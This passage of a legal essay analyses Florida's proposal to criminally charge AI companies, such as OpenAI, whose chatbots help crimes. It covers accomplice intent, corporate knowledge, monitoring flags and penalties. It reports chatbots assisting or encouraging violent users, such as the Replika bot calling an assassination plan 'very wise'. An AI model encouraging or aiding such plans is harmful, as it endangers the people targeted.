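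A federal judge returned the suit to the state courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the request as undecided in mid-November. The widow of one of the university victims is suing OpenAI separately, and in October she argued against its free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

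On 8 September, Uthmeier announced his proposal for a new criminal law. It would cover companies that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. His office released no full text and did not say how much a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Without a special session, Florida's legislators cannot consider a bill before March 2027. As of early December, there was no sign of a published bill or of criminal charges against OpenAI.

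### If the chatbot were a person

In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier argues that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Since nobody can charge a chatbot, he wants to be able to charge the company that designed it, trained it and sells subscriptions to it.

The comparison leaves out intent. Florida's standard jury instruction on accomplices requires an act or word that helps or encourages the crime, and also "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A porter who told Ikner when the student union was busiest, without intending to help a crime, would not be guilty of murder. A person who had followed the whole conversation might have a weaker defence, because Ikner allegedly also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention. But even someone who guessed the plan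 and carelessly kept talking would not necessarily have wanted anyone to die.

Of the two elements, the act of helping is easier to prove. English courts have accepted very slight encouragement. Krook (2026) recounts in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that judges in one case said a man who replies "oh goody" to a plan to kill someone's wife has done enough. He compares this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It answered, "That's very wise." Police caught Chail in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and the judge who sentenced him found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accomplice.

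OpenAI's point about public sources is therefore weaker in accomplice law than it would be under California's SB 53, which excludes public information. An accomplice's help usually has to make the crime easier, but it need not be essential. A friend who lends a burglar a ladder is guilty even if the burglar had one at home. The point is stronger on intent, because a company that gives everybody the same routine facts is unlikely to want any particular customer to commit a crime.

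Uthmeier's theory fails on intent because it combines a machine's act with the state of mind of an imaginary human. No court treats a model as having a guilty mind, whatever goes on inside it, and Krook notes that the law still classifies AI as software or property. The law does hold people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who cannot be guilty. If a woman intentionally kills someone by having a child deliver a poisoned cake, she is the murderer and the child is only her instrument. But if ChatGPT were treated as OpenAI's instrument, a prosecutor would still have to find someone at OpenAI who intended the shooting.

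Uthmeier has described the knowledge or intent he is looking for in several ways. In April he wanted to know who at OpenAI "knew what, designed what or should have known what". He also spoke of people who knew that such tragedies "might take place" and carried on for profit. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that in September he asked about "intentionality". A bill would have to choose among these standards. "Should have known" is negligence, knowing that something might happen is closer to recklessness, and intentionality is what accomplice law already requires.

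### How a company comes to know something

Uthmeier is right that convicting companies is not new. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its employees had paid to sugar shippers. Under the federal rule that followed, known as vicarious liability, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. For serious crimes, some states also look for the involvement of a senior manager.

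After an airliner crashed in the Everglades in 1996, killing 110 people, Florida prosecutors charged SabreTech, the maintenance firm whose workers had mishandled oxygen generators that went into the hold, with murder and manslaughter. The firm eventually pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste charge, and prosecutors dropped the other charges.

SabreTech had workers whose conduct a jury could examine. Vicarious liability holds a company responsible for an employee's crime, but a chatbot is not an employee. A legislature could treat a model as an employee for this purpose, but it would then have to create a test for what the model "knew".

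Some American courts have combined what several employees knew to decide what their company knew. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew large sums in cash using several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew, even if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting rule. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987. This "collective knowledge" doctrine remains disputed. In 2010 another appeals court rejected it in a civil fraud case, because it could make a company guilty of deceit when nobody in it had deceived anyone. The doctrine also covers only what employees knew, so it would not count the contents of a log that no employee had opened.

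British courts traditionally held a company guilty only if the people who directed it were at fault. Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price in 1971 because the manager at fault ran only a single shop. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of an economic crime if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within his or her authority, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to crimes in general. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it. The head of safety at company C would probably qualify, but a contractor reading flagged messages would not. The extension makes it easier to convict a company, but only when a senior manager has committed an offence.

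In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court dealt more directly with automated decisions. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the judges had to decide whether one side had known of the mistake. They looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach was workable for a program that followed fixed rules, but a language model's developers do not write its answers, and none of them could have known in 2024 what Ikner would ask in 2025.

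### Knowing about some users and knowing about one

A large AI company can be certain that some of its users are criminals but not know which ones. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that similar knowledge did not make social media companies accomplices to terrorism. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law on aiding terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had done too little to prevent it. The Court reasoned that the companies had treated the group like any other user, and that the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

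The comparison with Twitter helps OpenAI, but it has two weaknesses. A chatbot composes an answer for one user, which is more active help than carrying other people's messages, as Twitter did. The Court also left open the possibility that suppliers of unusually dangerous goods could be held liable, citing a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a doctor more morphine than any honest practice could use. Expert help with a mass-casualty weapon is more likely to fall under that exception than advice about a handgun.

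The Court applied the same approach to gun manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through the usual channels. The justices unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding the dealers' crimes, partly because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with.

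*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, went further, although it concerned copyright. Music companies had repeatedly told Cox, an internet provider, that certain subscribers were downloading songs illegally, and Cox left them connected. A jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court rejected the view that a company is liable merely for serving a particular user it knows is infringing. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, wrote that the Court had apparently abandoned a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years. Two justices wanted to keep ordinary aiding-and-abetting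 liability available in copyright cases, but agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent.

If a criminal court borrowed the reasoning in *Cox*, company C could read a user's plan, leave the account open and still not be an accomplice. That result would be alarming for weapons, but Florida can avoid it by writing a different rule, because these three decisions interpret federal law and do not prevent the state from doing so. Justice Thomas observed in the main opinion in *Cox* that when Congress wants to punish helpers, it ordinarily says so in the statute. The knowledge provision of the American bomb-teaching law is an example.

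### Does a flag count as knowledge?

Chat services use software to look for dangerous conversations, and some send the results to human reviewers. Under a law based on specific knowledge, it is hard to decide when the company has that knowledge.

In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning attacks. Its software catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 of the other users. Even a detector this accurate produces about 10,000 false alarms, so a flagged user has roughly a 1% chance of being an attacker. If reviewers then keep all 99 attackers flagged and clear 99% of the false alarms, about half of the accounts still flagged belong to attackers.

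A flag alone should therefore not count as knowledge, and it falls far short of the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires. A reviewer who reads the conversation can learn enough to meet either standard, especially if the user has stated a plan outright, but will often be left with a strong suspicion. For those cases, a statute could require the company to act on a reasonable belief without treating it as though it had known all along.

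Company staff already face such decisions. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had banned the account of the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, about eight months before the attack. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. A rule based on unread logs would make no difference in such a case, because staff had reviewed the conversations. The law would need to specify what staff must do after such a review.

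Uthmeier thinks Ikner's questions should at least have led to a warning to the police, who could have made their own assessment. That is reasonable if the questions were as he describes, but most flagged users would be novelists, students and people in distress, and a company that feared prosecution would report far more of them. OpenAI said in April that it tries to balance safety with privacy and other civil liberties, but a legislature would still have to decide what that balance should be.

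A rule based on knowledge would give C a reason not to read its logs, as the American weapons statutes do, but requiring intent can also discourage monitoring. The two justices who wrote separately in *Cox* warned that internet providers now had little reason to keep their policies against repeat offenders, because they no longer faced a realistic risk of liability, whatever they knew.

A better rule would require reasonable monitoring of high-risk services and protect a company that acts promptly on what it finds. The federal reporting law on child abuse images requires companies to report the images they know about, but not to search for them. For weapons, a duty to search seems justified for the most capable models. But in the United States, if the government orders a company to search users' conversations, defendants may argue that the company was acting for the police and needed a warrant.

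### What "practical control" covers

The best feature of Uthmeier's test is that a company could not escape it by calling itself a platform, or by putting the model in one subsidiary and the website in another. The test also covers whoever can change the safety settings, which is sensible because that company may be the only one able to stop the chatbot from helping.

But a company's control over its chatbot is only a reason to hold it responsible, and the proposal so far does not require the company to have done anything wrong with that control. In the nearest American precedent, *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president for rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. He was fined $250. A conviction connected to a mass killing would damage a company far more, even if the only penalty were a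 fine.

The test also does not specify when a company must have control. A developer that fully controls a model's training has no control over a copy downloaded a year later. "Distribute" could cover an app store, and a cloud firm that rents out the computers might have enough control over deployment to qualify, although neither chose the model's safety settings. A bill should base liability on whether the company controlled the particular decision that allowed the help.

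It is equally unclear how the system must be involved. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes a product that "participates in a crime". Most fraudsters will soon use AI to write their emails, but nobody would say that correcting their spelling makes the AI's supplier a criminal. Defining assistance as specific instructions or advice on a particular person's attempt would work much better for a weapons law.

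### Penalties for a company

Uthmeier acknowledged that a state cannot imprison a company, which is a practical problem for his murder theory. Florida punishes first-degree murder with death or life imprisonment, and its general provision on fines excludes capital crimes. A company convicted under the existing law might face little beyond an order to compensate the victims, which helps explain why he wants new penalties.

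The proposal lists fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and possibly suspension of business in the state. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes the first three as penalties that follow a conviction. Some of these penalties would be much more useful in a weapons law than others.

Fines would have to be very large to influence a company's decisions. Florida values OpenAI at over $850 billion in its complaint, so the $500,000 maximum for an organisation under the federal bomb-teaching law would make no difference to the company. A fine based on turnover, like the EU's, would affect its decisions. If the criminal court ordered the company to compensate victims, they would not need to file a separate lawsuit, but the prosecutor would still have to connect their losses to the company's offence.

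Monitoring looks more useful. American companies have often accepted an outside monitor after bribery or fraud cases, and a monitor at an AI company could check whether the company tests new models, staffs its review team and acts on warnings. The court would need to find someone with the technical knowledge who did not already work for the company or a competitor. In the civil suit, Florida is seeking something similar by requesting independent guardrails. This route does not require a conviction and could produce results sooner.

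Suspension is the harshest penalty on the list, since it would also take the service away from every lawful user in Florida. It should normally wait until the company has used up its appeals. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies after a conviction in 2002, and the firm had almost no business left by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. A judge could reasonably act faster if the service were still giving out weapons advice, but an order to switch off that function would usually be enough.

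### Companies A, B and C under the proposal

OpenAI both built ChatGPT and runs it, so it is both company A and company C. The Florida case is therefore little help in deciding how to divide responsibility among three businesses. On the published description, all three would have practical control over something: A over design and the original training, B over further training, and C over deployment and safety settings. Whether they were guilty of helping the user would depend almost entirely on the mental element, which Uthmeier has yet to choose.

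| What the prosecutor must prove, besides control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The company should have known of the danger | Probably guilty if it never tested the effect of cheap fine-tuning | Probably guilty if it did not repeat the safety tests | Probably guilty if it had no filter or monitoring |
| It knew that some users would misuse the model | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
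| It knew of this user's plan | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the law counts the unread log as knowledge |
| It intended the crime | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The third row shows why general knowledge is a poor test for a crime. It would convict careful companies along with careless ones, since both know that a product with millions of users will attract a few dangerous people. The standard in the fourth row is fair to C but leaves A and B with no risk of criminal liability, even if B deliberately removed the refusals. A legislature that wants to hold A and B liable would do better to create a duty to test or a failure-to-prevent offence than to treat them as accomplices to someone they have never heard of.

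A might also fall outside the law for a reason Uthmeier probably did not intend. State AG Report describes the companies covered as those that own, control, distribute "and profit from" the system. If the bill makes profit a condition, A could argue that it earned nothing from the copy B used, because it gives its weights away. If profit is not a condition, the law covers A, but the strongest penalty would have little effect, because suspending A's business in Florida would leave every downloaded copy of the model working.
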